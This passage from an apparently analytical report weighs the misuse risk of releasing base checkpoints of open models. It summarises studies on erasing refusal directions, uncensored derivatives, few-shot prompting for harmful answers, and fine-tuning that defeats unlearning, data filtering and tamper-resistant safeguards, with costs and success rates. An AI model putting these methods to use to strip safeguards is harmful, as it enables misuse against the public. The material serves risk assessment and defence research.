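| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% and 84.1% | 3.6% and 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 and Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7% and 73.6% | 3.7% and 4.0% |
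| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% and 88.5% | 4.7% and 18.0% |

The newer model kept more refusals in both Qwen pairs and the OLMo pair, about the same number in the Mistral pair, and far fewer in the Gemma pair. Even the most resistant of the newer models, Qwen3.5-4B, went from refusing 88.5% of requests to 18%.

Individual methods failed more often than the table suggests. When Young used direction-based methods, Olmo 3.1 kept an average of 37 percentage points more refusals than OLMo 2, but the broader method worked slightly better on Olmo 3.1 than on OLMo 2. On Qwen3.8, the broader method left 40% of requests refused, while one of the direction-based methods left 14%. One direction-based edit had no useful effect on Gemma 4. Someone who tried only one method might conclude that a new model is robust, even though at least one method was effective on every newer model in the study.

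Other people have removed more refusals than Young did with this budget. Public derivatives of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B refused 1.4% and 0.7% of the same requests, and their average exam scores were within a point of the original models'. So the refusals remaining in the table are partly due to the limited search, and a more persistent attacker could probably remove most of them.

The differences between generations are also quite uncertain. Young ran each search only once on the larger models. Repeating the searches on the two small Qwen models changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points, and by 25 in one case. Given this variation, only Olmo 3.1's resistance to direction-based methods stood out clearly, and even that depended on how large the variation is. The results also depended on the choice of requests. Gemma 4 seemed more resistant than Gemma 2 to direction-based methods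 because of one set of malicious coding requests that Young had compiled, but it was less resistant on the public benchmarks.

Where the newer model held up better, something other than better safety training may be the cause. Qwen3.8 and Mistral Small 3.2 already refused more than their predecessors, so they had more refusals to remove. The models also differ in architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models process each layer's output in a way that lets part of an erased direction through, which makes some edits less effective. An attacker who understands this can correct for it, although in Young's tests the correction sometimes made the model much less capable.

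The study has other limits. Young disabled the models' step-by-step reasoning, didn't check the automatic judge against human ratings, and didn't test fine-tuning attacks, which might remove refusals that these edits didn't. A second automatic judge classed only about three-quarters of the larger edited models' non-refusing responses as harmful.

None of this suggests that costs would rise much. Even if newer models required a search ten times as long as the slower method's 81 minutes, the GPU time would cost about $54 at the assumed price, which would hardly matter to a hobbyist. But a novice may give up after one failed attempt, so a model that resists the most popular tool could stop some novices, at least until someone publishes a derivative that works.

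Most of the strongest open models are much larger than the ones Young tested. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) erased the refusal direction in a model with 320 billion parameters, which reduced refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven benchmarks. They detected no loss of ability, although some refusals remained in a few categories. Hardware is more of an obstacle at this scale. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight high-end GPUs but couldn't use their standard tools on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy. But a base checkpoint of that size also takes a lot of hardware to run.

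### Turning a chat model back into something like a base

A chat model without refusals is still an assistant. With gpt-oss-20b-base, Jack Morris tried to undo more of the post-training, so that the model would continue text as a base checkpoint does. Morris told VentureBeat that prompting the model into this behavior hadn't worked. Morris then used a small amount of training, on the theory that most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in the weights and that little training was needed to bring it back. Morris trained about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the total, on some 20,000 web documents, which took four days on eight GPUs.

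At the assumed $4 an hour, that is about $3,000, or hundreds of times the cost of the searches for edits that remove refusals. Someone who only wants answers to harmful questions would have little reason to pay that much.

There is some evidence that the training worked. The modified model produces ordinary text instead of reasoning step by step, and it gives instructions that the original would refuse to give. It also reproduced, word for word, three of the six book excerpts that Morris tried. Those passages were most likely in the weights already, since the model probably didn't learn them from the 20,000 web documents used in training. But the change was incomplete. The model sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot if the text looks like a conversation with an assistant, and it can still work through reasoning tasks in its original chat format, with some loss of quality.

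After questions and criticism online, Morris clarified that he claimed only to have recovered the base model's "distribution" with "some error," not its weights. This means the new model should assign roughly the same probabilities as the base model to possible continuations of a text.

Even this weaker claim is hard to check, because OpenAI hasn't published the original base checkpoint. The book excerpts are evidence that memorized text survived post-training, but the model could retain that text and still continue other documents quite differently from OpenAI's base. Training on web pages would make almost any model write more like a web page. VentureBeat mentions critics who suspect that gpt-oss learned largely from synthetic data. If they are right, the original base may write less like the web than Morris's version does.

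It is also unclear how well the imitation would work as a starting point for further training. Morris planned to try the approach on other chat models, such as Alibaba's Qwen. That could be a better test, because Alibaba has published the base checkpoints of some Qwen models, so researchers could compare the imitation with the original.

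## Experiments comparing base checkpoints with chat checkpoints

The worry about base releases rests on the claims that a base checkpoint needs no jailbreak and that misusing it takes less skill than misusing the chat version. Researchers have tested the first claim by sending the same harmful requests to the base and chat versions of a model. The evidence on skill is more indirect and comes mostly from studies of how well people can prompt a base checkpoint to act like an assistant.

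### Whether base checkpoints answer harmful requests

In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) sent 20 harmful requests to each of 14 models, including two base checkpoints. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 75% of them as a base checkpoint and 57% as a chat checkpoint. The gap was much wider for Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with 88% as a base checkpoint and 30% as a chat checkpoint.

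Compliance varied widely among the chat checkpoints. Google's gemma-2-9b-it complied with 5% of the requests, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 95%, more than either base checkpoint. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a compliance rate of about 70% for the same Mistral model on a different set of harmful requests. If a chat checkpoint rarely refuses, users can't avoid many refusals by switching to its base checkpoint.

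Uncensored derivatives of the chat checkpoint are the right comparison where they exist, and they complied more often than the base checkpoint. Two derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B's chat checkpoint complied with 93% and 97% of Messenger's requests, while the base checkpoint complied with 75%. A derivative of gemma-2-9b-it complied with all of them.

These figures are rough because they come from only 20 requests, each worth five percentage points. Some rates, such as 57%, fall between multiples of five, apparently because partial compliance counted as half. The gap between the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B is about four answers and could easily be chance. The gap for Llama-3.2-3B is about 12 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance.

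The scoring is a bigger problem. Messenger's program looked for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each response, so a model that rambled or changed the subject counted as compliant. Base checkpoints often do this. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a base checkpoint given a plain question may repeat it, invent more questions or add background instead of answering. The 75% and 88% therefore probably overstate how often the base checkpoints gave any harmful help.

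Phrase matching can also count too many refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of counting refusals with two people's judgments, using ten prompts and 20 models. Phrase matching had a correlation of about 0.75 with the human labels, and the best AI judge had one of about 0.98. Phrase matching tended to overcount because it flagged disclaimers in answers that were otherwise fine.

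Two other studies tested the same question with more requests. Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, sent 200 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of three recent models, without any jailbreak. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, sent 100 harmful requests to three older models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The table shows all the results, converted to the share of harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

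| Model | Study | Base checkpoint | Chat checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Messenger | 88% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Messenger | 75% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peng and colleagues | 52.5% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Peng and colleagues | 70.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Peng and colleagues | 2.5% | 0% |
| Average of three older models | Kissane and colleagues | 52% | 10% |

Every base checkpoint in the table refused less often than its chat version, but none complied with every request. The base checkpoint of Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% of requests, more than most of the chat checkpoints did.

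Llama-3.1-8B's chat checkpoint complied with 57% of requests in one study and 4% in the other, a difference that is hard to explain. Messenger's set included categories such as expert advice, which a chat model may be more likely to answer, and with only 20 requests, chance could affect the rate a lot. The disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single rate.

### Why a base checkpoint would refuse

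A base checkpoint imitates its pretraining text, so its refusals depend on what was in that text. Peng and colleagues suggest that developers now filter pretraining data for safety or add examples of safe behavior. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a direct test of adding such examples. The team pretrained its own models, some on text with added reflections about safety. On one benchmark, harmful requests succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base checkpoint, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against the two versions with safety reflections.

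Base checkpoints may also refuse because their web training data included refusals written by earlier chatbots. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kissane and colleagues found that the LLaMA 1 base checkpoint refused about half of the harmful requests, even though Meta collected the model's web data before ChatGPT came out. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations that its chat version gave.

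A simpler explanation is that assistants in ordinary writing often turn down criminal requests, and the base checkpoint predicts that. A test reported in the comments on the same post fits this explanation. Pythia 12B, an older research model pretrained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests when the text only labeled the speakers as a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when the text began by describing the assistant as helpful and polite. Many of those refusals were what the team calls "incompetent", meaning the model claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

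Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base checkpoint's behavior a lot, and that readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact refusal rates. This sensitivity to wording makes the refusals weak protection, since someone who knows how base checkpoints work can write a different prompt.

Only some modern base checkpoints refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from its published training stages on 60 harmful requests. The base checkpoint refused very few, and all four later checkpoints refused nearly all of them. The first of the four had been through only supervised fine-tuning, so that stage was enough to produce refusal.

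Whether a base checkpoint needs a jailbreak therefore depends on how its developer pretrained it. When it does refuse, the jailbreak is much the same as for a chat checkpoint. Kissane and colleagues erased the refusal direction in the base checkpoints of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which almost eliminated their refusals, though the same edit didn't work on LLaMA 1. But an attacker could instead make this edit to the chat checkpoint and end up with a working assistant.

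### How useful the answers are

A response that doesn't refuse may still be unhelpful. Wang and colleagues tried to measure the quality of harmful answers by asking five base checkpoints (Llama 2 in three sizes, Baichuan2 7B and InternLM 7B) 240 questions. The questions covered eight kinds of misuse, including fraud, malware and physical harm.

GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth (how well the answer supports its claims) and technical detail, and the team averaged the five scores. The team compared plain questions with several kinds of few-shot prompting and with chat checkpoints it had fine-tuned on harmful data. One of the prompts came from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which introduced a method for making a base checkpoint act as an assistant by giving it three worked examples and a list of rules. That prompt was designed for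 harmless use, and its rules require the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Llama 2 model and method | Relevance | Detail | Average of all five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, plain question | 3.93 | 2.18 | 3.05 |
| 7B base, general assistant prompt | 2.52 | 1.98 | 3.61 |
| 7B base, hand-written harmful examples | 4.44 | 3.52 | 4.30 |
| 7B chat, fine-tuned on harmful data | 3.92 | 2.85 | 3.93 |
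| 70B base, plain question | 3.55 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| 70B base, general assistant prompt | 1.22 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| 70B base, hand-written harmful examples | 4.22 | 3.30 | 4.20 |
| 70B chat, fine-tuned on harmful data | 3.14 | 2.28 | 3.70 |

The Llama 2 base checkpoints usually stayed on topic but gave little detail when prompted without examples. Adding hand-written examples to the prompt improved their answers a lot, raising their average score above that of the maliciously fine-tuned chat checkpoints. The same was true of Baichuan2 and InternLM.

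The average is a poor measure of harm, though, because a model that refuses almost everything can appear riskier than one that usually tries to answer. A relevance score of 1 means an answer is off topic or refuses the request. With the general assistant prompt, the 70B model scored 1.22 for relevance, so it almost never gave the help requested. But it scored 4.99 for both clarity and accuracy, because a polite refusal is clear and contains no errors. Its average was 3.29, higher than the 3.13 it got for answering plain questions, even though those answers were far more relevant.

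Relevance and detail scores are better guides than accuracy scores to whether an answer would help someone. The accuracy scores depend on GPT-4 recognizing mistakes in harmful instructions, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work. The base checkpoints with hand-written examples still score higher than the fine-tuned chat checkpoints on both relevance and detail, so the ranking is the same without the accuracy scores.

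The comparison with fine-tuning is also weaker than it looks. The fine-tuned 70B chat model scored 3.14 for relevance, lower than the base checkpoint scored on plain questions, which suggests it still refused or missed the point quite often. Lermen and colleagues had already removed nearly all of the same chat model's refusals in 2023. The team also gave the fine-tuned models only plain questions, while the base checkpoints had carefully written examples to follow. The experiment is good evidence that well-prompted base checkpoints could give detailed harmful answers, but it doesn't show that they were better than the best derivatives of the time.

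### How much skill few-shot prompting takes

Wang and colleagues concluded that their method needs no specialized knowledge and that "almost anyone" could use it, but they didn't test this on anyone. Researchers who knew what a good harmful answer looked like wrote the examples, and the detail in their answers mattered. When the team replaced those answers with simpler ones, the 7B model's average fell from 4.30 to 3.75 and its detail score from 3.52 to 2.83.

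The general assistant prompt is probably closer to what a beginner would try, since it is public and makes a base checkpoint much easier to talk to. But it also made the Llama 2 base checkpoints less likely to help with harmful requests, especially the largest one. A beginner who copied it might conclude that the base checkpoint had been through safety training.

However, someone only has to write a good set of examples once. A few-shot prompt is text, so people can copy and share it as easily as an uncensored derivative. The "almost anyone" claim is plausible for people who find a working prompt and can run the model, but much less so if they have to write the prompt themselves.

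Tests on harmless tasks give a better idea of how well few-shot prompting can replace post-training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that the Mistral-7B base checkpoint, prompted with three examples, scored 4.63 on the paper's own benchmark, while Mistral's official chat version scored 4.44. This suggested that post-training might matter less than people thought.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on more models using MT-Bench, a ten-point test in which each question has a follow-up. The base checkpoint of Llama-2-70B averaged 7.11, nearly matching the chat version's 7.20. The gap was much larger for stronger models. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 as a base checkpoint and 8.74 as a chat checkpoint. For GPT-4, whose base checkpoint OpenAI shared with the team but never published,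 the scores were 6.50 and 8.99.

Most of the difference came from the follow-up questions. The Llama-3-70B base checkpoint scored 7.71 on first questions, compared with 8.96 for the chat version, and 5.09 on follow-ups, compared with 8.51. One reason is that the examples in the prompt contained only single questions. When the team added follow-ups to the examples, the Llama-3.1-8B base checkpoint improved from 5.31 to 6.44 on follow-ups, still below its chat version's 7.73.

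Better examples narrowed the gap further. With six examples chosen with the help of an automatic search, the Llama-3.1-8B base checkpoint scored 7.81 on first questions, against 8.27 for the chat version. Adding more randomly chosen examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30. Shuffling the answers in the set of six so that they no longer matched the questions reduced the score to 2.13.

Base checkpoints were also much more sensitive to the settings that control how a model picks each next token. With good settings, Mistral-7B's base checkpoint did reasonably well with no examples in the prompt, while the chat version gave good answers under almost any settings. Someone who downloads a chat model can therefore get a sensible reply with the default settings, but with a base checkpoint they may get nonsense and not know whether the cause is the model, the prompt or the settings.

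All of these tests used harmless questions. For harmful ones, the prompt usually needs examples of harmful answers, which a novice has to obtain. An uncensored derivative could write them, but a novice who has one doesn't need the base checkpoint.

### Few-shot prompting also works on chat checkpoints

If few-shot prompting worked only on base checkpoints, releasing one would add a way to get harmful output that the chat weights don't offer. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested few-shot prompting on four chat models. They placed between 4 and 128 worked examples before a harmful request and varied how many of the examples were harmful. They measured compliance on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples.

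Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B were generally more likely to comply with the harmful request when given more harmful examples, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hardly changed. Harmless examples made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply, made no clear difference to OLMo, and made gpt-oss-20b very slightly more likely to comply.

The order of the examples also mattered. With the same number of harmful and harmless examples, the most and least effective orders differed by 35 percentage points for Gemma, about 19 for Llama and about 13 for OLMo. Someone who had never studied this could easily choose a poor order and get far fewer answers, so few-shot prompting takes some skill on chat checkpoints as well.

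In an intermediate OLMo checkpoint that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, as if it had learned a general habit of saying yes. The effect disappeared after preference tuning. A base checkpoint, which has been through neither stage, might show the same effect, but Dai and Patel left base checkpoints for future work.

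For three of the four models, someone with a good set of examples could get at least some harmful answers directly from the chat checkpoint. The base checkpoint might comply more often, but it would also be a worse assistant. Few-shot prompting failed on the fourth model, gpt-oss-20b, whose base checkpoint OpenAI has not published. Releasing that base could make few-shot prompting work for this model for the first time. However, people could already use existing derivatives instead, including the version of gpt-oss-20b without refusals that Dai and Patel used to write the answers in their examples.

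### What is known about real users

In these experiments, automatic judges graded models' answers to prompts that researchers wrote. None of the experiments gave base and chat checkpoints to people and measured what they could accomplish with them. The scores therefore show what a model can produce for someone who already knows how to use it, not how much skill a person needs to use it.

The experiments can't show whether prompting a base checkpoint takes closer to 5 hours or 1 hour, the two figures in the worked example. They do suggest that the time would vary a lot, from minutes for someone with a good prompt to much longer for someone who starts with none. A direct test could randomly assign novices a base checkpoint, an uncensored derivative or the original chat checkpoint, and measure how long each group takes to get correct answers to difficult but harmless questions.

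They also cast doubt on the example's assumption that every route gives equally good help. If a base checkpoint gives vaguer answers or loses track of the conversation after the first question, a novice may need more time to get the same help, or may never get it.

### Ability on short questions and long tasks

The published results for *DeepSeek-V4* give an idea of what a large modern base checkpoint can do. DeepSeek tested its base and chat checkpoints mostly on different benchmarks, but used two for both. The chat version can answer immediately or reason first, with several levels of effort.

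| Test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Base checkpoint | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 55.2 | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) | 73.5 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition math) | Not reported | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| SWE Verified (fixing real software) | Not reported | 73.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | Not reported | 59.1 | 67.9 |
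| BrowseComp (finding information online) | Not reported | Not reported | 83.4 |

On short factual questions, the base checkpoint scored ten points higher than the chat version without reasoning, and almost as high as the chat version at maximum effort. The smaller V4-Flash shows the same pattern, with scores of 30.1 for the base, 23.1 for chat without reasoning and 34.1 for chat at maximum effort. The comparison isn't exact, because the base checkpoints were given 25 worked examples first. Still, the results support the premise that the base and chat checkpoints contain roughly the same factual knowledge, and an attacker who only wants facts would lose little by using the base.

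The base does worse on MMLU-Pro, where it helps to work through a problem. For the agentic tests, in which a model takes many actions to finish a task, *DeepSeek-V4* gives only chat results. The base's scores on these tests are unknown and could be above zero, especially since DeepSeek included data from agent tasks late in pretraining. But the tests require a model to use tools in a fixed format, read the results and decide what to do next, and DeepSeek did much of the training for those skills after the base checkpoint.

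### Whether post-training creates ability or brings it out

If post-training only makes existing abilities easier to reach, a determined attacker might get them from the base checkpoint. Researchers debate whether reinforcement learning does only this. Most of the debate concerns training in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and is rewarded for correct attempts.

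*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base checkpoints with versions trained this way, using a measure called pass@k. This is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base checkpoint that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. If a trained model solves the same problem 60% of the time, its lead shrinks from 55 percentage points on one attempt to about 8 over 50.

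The experiments covered several model families and training methods. The main finding was that the base checkpoints already contained the lines of reasoning the trained models used. Training made the correct ones more likely. But the base checkpoint could sometimes solve problems that the trained model no longer solved at any number of attempts tested.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) largely accepts this account of standard training and attributes it to the model learning only from its successful attempts. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it never solves, which are exactly the ones that would require new abilities. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls what the model practices on and when, can overcome this limit and take a model beyond what its base could do.

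So post-training can do more than bring out abilities the base already has, even if it often did only that in 2025. DeepSeek's use of separate specialists could also add abilities, though nobody seems to have tested its base and chat checkpoints with pass@k.

The risk of misuse depends more on whether the attacker can recognize the correct attempt. Someone looking for a software flaw can often run each attempt and see whether it works, so a base checkpoint that succeeds once in 50 tries could be useful. Someone who wants instructions for making a dangerous substance usually can't check them safely. A novice with 50 different answers, most of them wrong, may be no better off. Experts can discard more bad answers, but they have less need for the model.

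Sometimes it takes even less to bring out a base checkpoint's ability. In the case mentioned earlier, dictating two tokens was enough to make one reason well. On problems like those, an attacker who knew which tokens to dictate would lose very little by starting from the base checkpoint instead of the chat one.

### What someone who wants an agent loses

A model is much more likely to fail a long task than a single question, because mistakes accumulate. If a task takes 20 steps and any failed step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 82% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes it only 36% of the time. Real agents can recover from some errors, but post-training improves that ability too.

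Repeated sampling also helps less on long tasks, because each attempt is expensive and some leave traces that could get an attacker caught. The low follow-up scores that Zhao and colleagues found also suggest that base checkpoints would struggle as agents, since an agent has to keep track of instructions and results over dozens of exchanges. Their models are old, and a base checkpoint that saw agent data in pretraining would probably do better, but none of these studies measured how much better.

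An attacker could fill the gap by post-training the base checkpoint. People already do this on a small scale. Messenger's 14 models included two called Dolphin, whose developers fine-tuned Llama base checkpoints on data without refusals. These two models complied with 82% and 95% of the harmful requests, about as many as the derivatives made from chat checkpoints. However, those percentages don't measure skill at long tasks. To match a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an agent, the attacker would have to recreate a large part of DeepSeek's post-training, which takes far more data, computing power and expertise than a typical fine-tune.

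The chat weights already include that training, and removing a chat model's refusals usually takes little compute and does little damage to its abilities. Nobody has thoroughly tested whether this holds for agent tasks in the largest models, but if it does, someone who wants a harmful agent has little reason to start from the base checkpoint.

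## Safeguards that a base release could undo

The argument that a base release adds little risk depends on two assumptions, that refusals are the only protection in the chat weights and that the base checkpoint contains no dangerous knowledge that the chat checkpoint lacks. One or both can fail if a developer tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of only training it to refuse. Doing this during pretraining protects both checkpoints, but doing it afterwards protects only the chat version, so a base release could expose the knowledge the developer tried to remove.

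### Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, after removing text related to biological weapons. Their filter started with a list of suspicious terms that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a less strict version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

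The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but scored near chance on the harder of two tests of biology relevant to weapons. The team then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models protected by the best post-training methods the team tried. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly weakened the post-training protections, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

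The team did not instruction-tune the models it tested, so they were in effect base checkpoints. Their resistance is direct evidence that a base checkpoint can have this kind of safeguard. If a developer filters pretraining text this way and then makes a chat version, also publishing the base gives an attacker no extra knowledge.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the paper's abstract. This ability helps only people who already have the right documents, and the team pointed out that such people could also read the documents themselves.

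Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped models from using the supplied text. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection, although fine-tuning a model and also supplying the text defeated every combination. If a developer used both safeguards, its base checkpoint would have only the filtering, so releasing it would give people a model without circuit breaking.

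### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted would cost about $50, provided that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues argued that anyone with the skill to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands.

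They thought the main obstacle might be getting the training text. The dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the dataset contained only fairly harmless material. Someone who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous techniques would need experts to find or write the right documents, which most novices couldn't afford.

That obstacle disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald's team removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the bigger ones. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it could be a more serious obstacle for much larger models.

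Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to strengthen pretraining safeguards by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have much dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole documents removed, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

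Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data, then, once every 50 training steps, reversed the usual training update on some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to reach the level of an unfiltered one. The unlearning column shows results for a post-training method applied to the filtered model.

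| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining made the knowledge 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone, with little effect on general text. Unlearning after pretraining made it only about 1.5 times harder. Two million tokens is still very little fine-tuning, and suppression's advantage was less clear on medical exam questions. On those questions, the suppressed model remained better protected than the document-filtered model, but by the end of the attack it was no better protected than the token-filtered model.

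Estimates differ on how much harder filtering is to undo than unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered documents and found a more than tenfold advantage over its post-training methods. Its filter was deliberately strict, and the paper measured answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford measured how well models predicted medical text. Either difference could affect the result, so the tenfold figure may not apply to other subjects.

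Filtering also doesn't work against every kind of misuse. Casper and colleagues concluded from existing studies that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for niche scientific topics or for a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. They left open whether it works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Writing a scam email takes only ordinary English, so there is little to filter out. For misuse like this, refusals may be the only protection in the weights.

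### The published base has to be the protected one

A pretraining safeguard survives a base release only if the released checkpoint was trained with it. O'Brien's team also released its unfiltered model so that other researchers could study what filtering changes. This does little harm because the model is weaker than other open models of its size. If a leading developer released an unfiltered version of a powerful model, attackers could download it.

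This mistake could become easier to make as methods get more complicated. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to pretrain a model so that specialized knowledge, such as virology or cybersecurity, collects in separate modules. Removing a module gives roughly the model that filtering would have produced. A developer could give trusted users the complete model and publish a version without the dangerous modules. Publishing the complete base checkpoint would undo that safeguard, even if the chat version lacked those modules.

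Intermediate checkpoints raise a similar problem. Glarou and Jaggi also tried starting suppression 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and later starts made the knowledge harder to restore. If a developer published intermediate checkpoints, as with Olmo 3, any saved before suppression began would be protected only by the filter.

### Removing knowledge after pretraining

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. RMU, a common method, trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. Such methods can make a model fail tests on the subject, but the knowledge often comes back after a little fine-tuning.

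Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this by simulating attacks during training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has already been through unlearning or refusal training. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy on the unwanted material for 64 steps, checks what the copy has relearned, and adjusts the original so that the next attack will work less well. In simplified form, it minimizes:

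*a* × (what an attacker recovers after fine-tuning) + *b* × (damage to other abilities)

The weights *a* and *b* set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The team applied TAR to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25%.

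| Subject | Original chat model | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method, but TAR also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 73% against the ordinary chat model.

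Later tests by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left TAR out of its own comparison partly for these reasons. Casper and colleagues drew on the same two studies and several others. They noted that papers proposing a defense often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, while the best result in independent tests was resistance to only several hundred steps.

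*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent test. The researchers attacked 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a difficult exam by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR did best among the five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model got about 18% on the exam, compared with 45% for the original, partly because some answers were in the wrong format.

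The team also applied seven defenses itself, to two chat models and one base checkpoint, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. Some did much better against a weakened attack. A defense called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker was limited to 64 steps and only 2% of the training data was harmful. But an attacker with the weights has no reason to accept those limits. The study mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it tested refusals, so it is weaker evidence about methods that remove knowledge.

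*TamperBench* also compared base and chat checkpoints without special defenses. In the Qwen3 family, the chat versions were slightly harder to turn into harmful models. Malicious attacks raised the average score to 0.76 for the Qwen3-4B chat version and 0.84 for its base. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions were easier to turn into harmful models, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. Ordinary post-training therefore doesn't seem to create a consistent barrier that a base release would let people avoid.

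### What an attacker saves by skipping the safeguard

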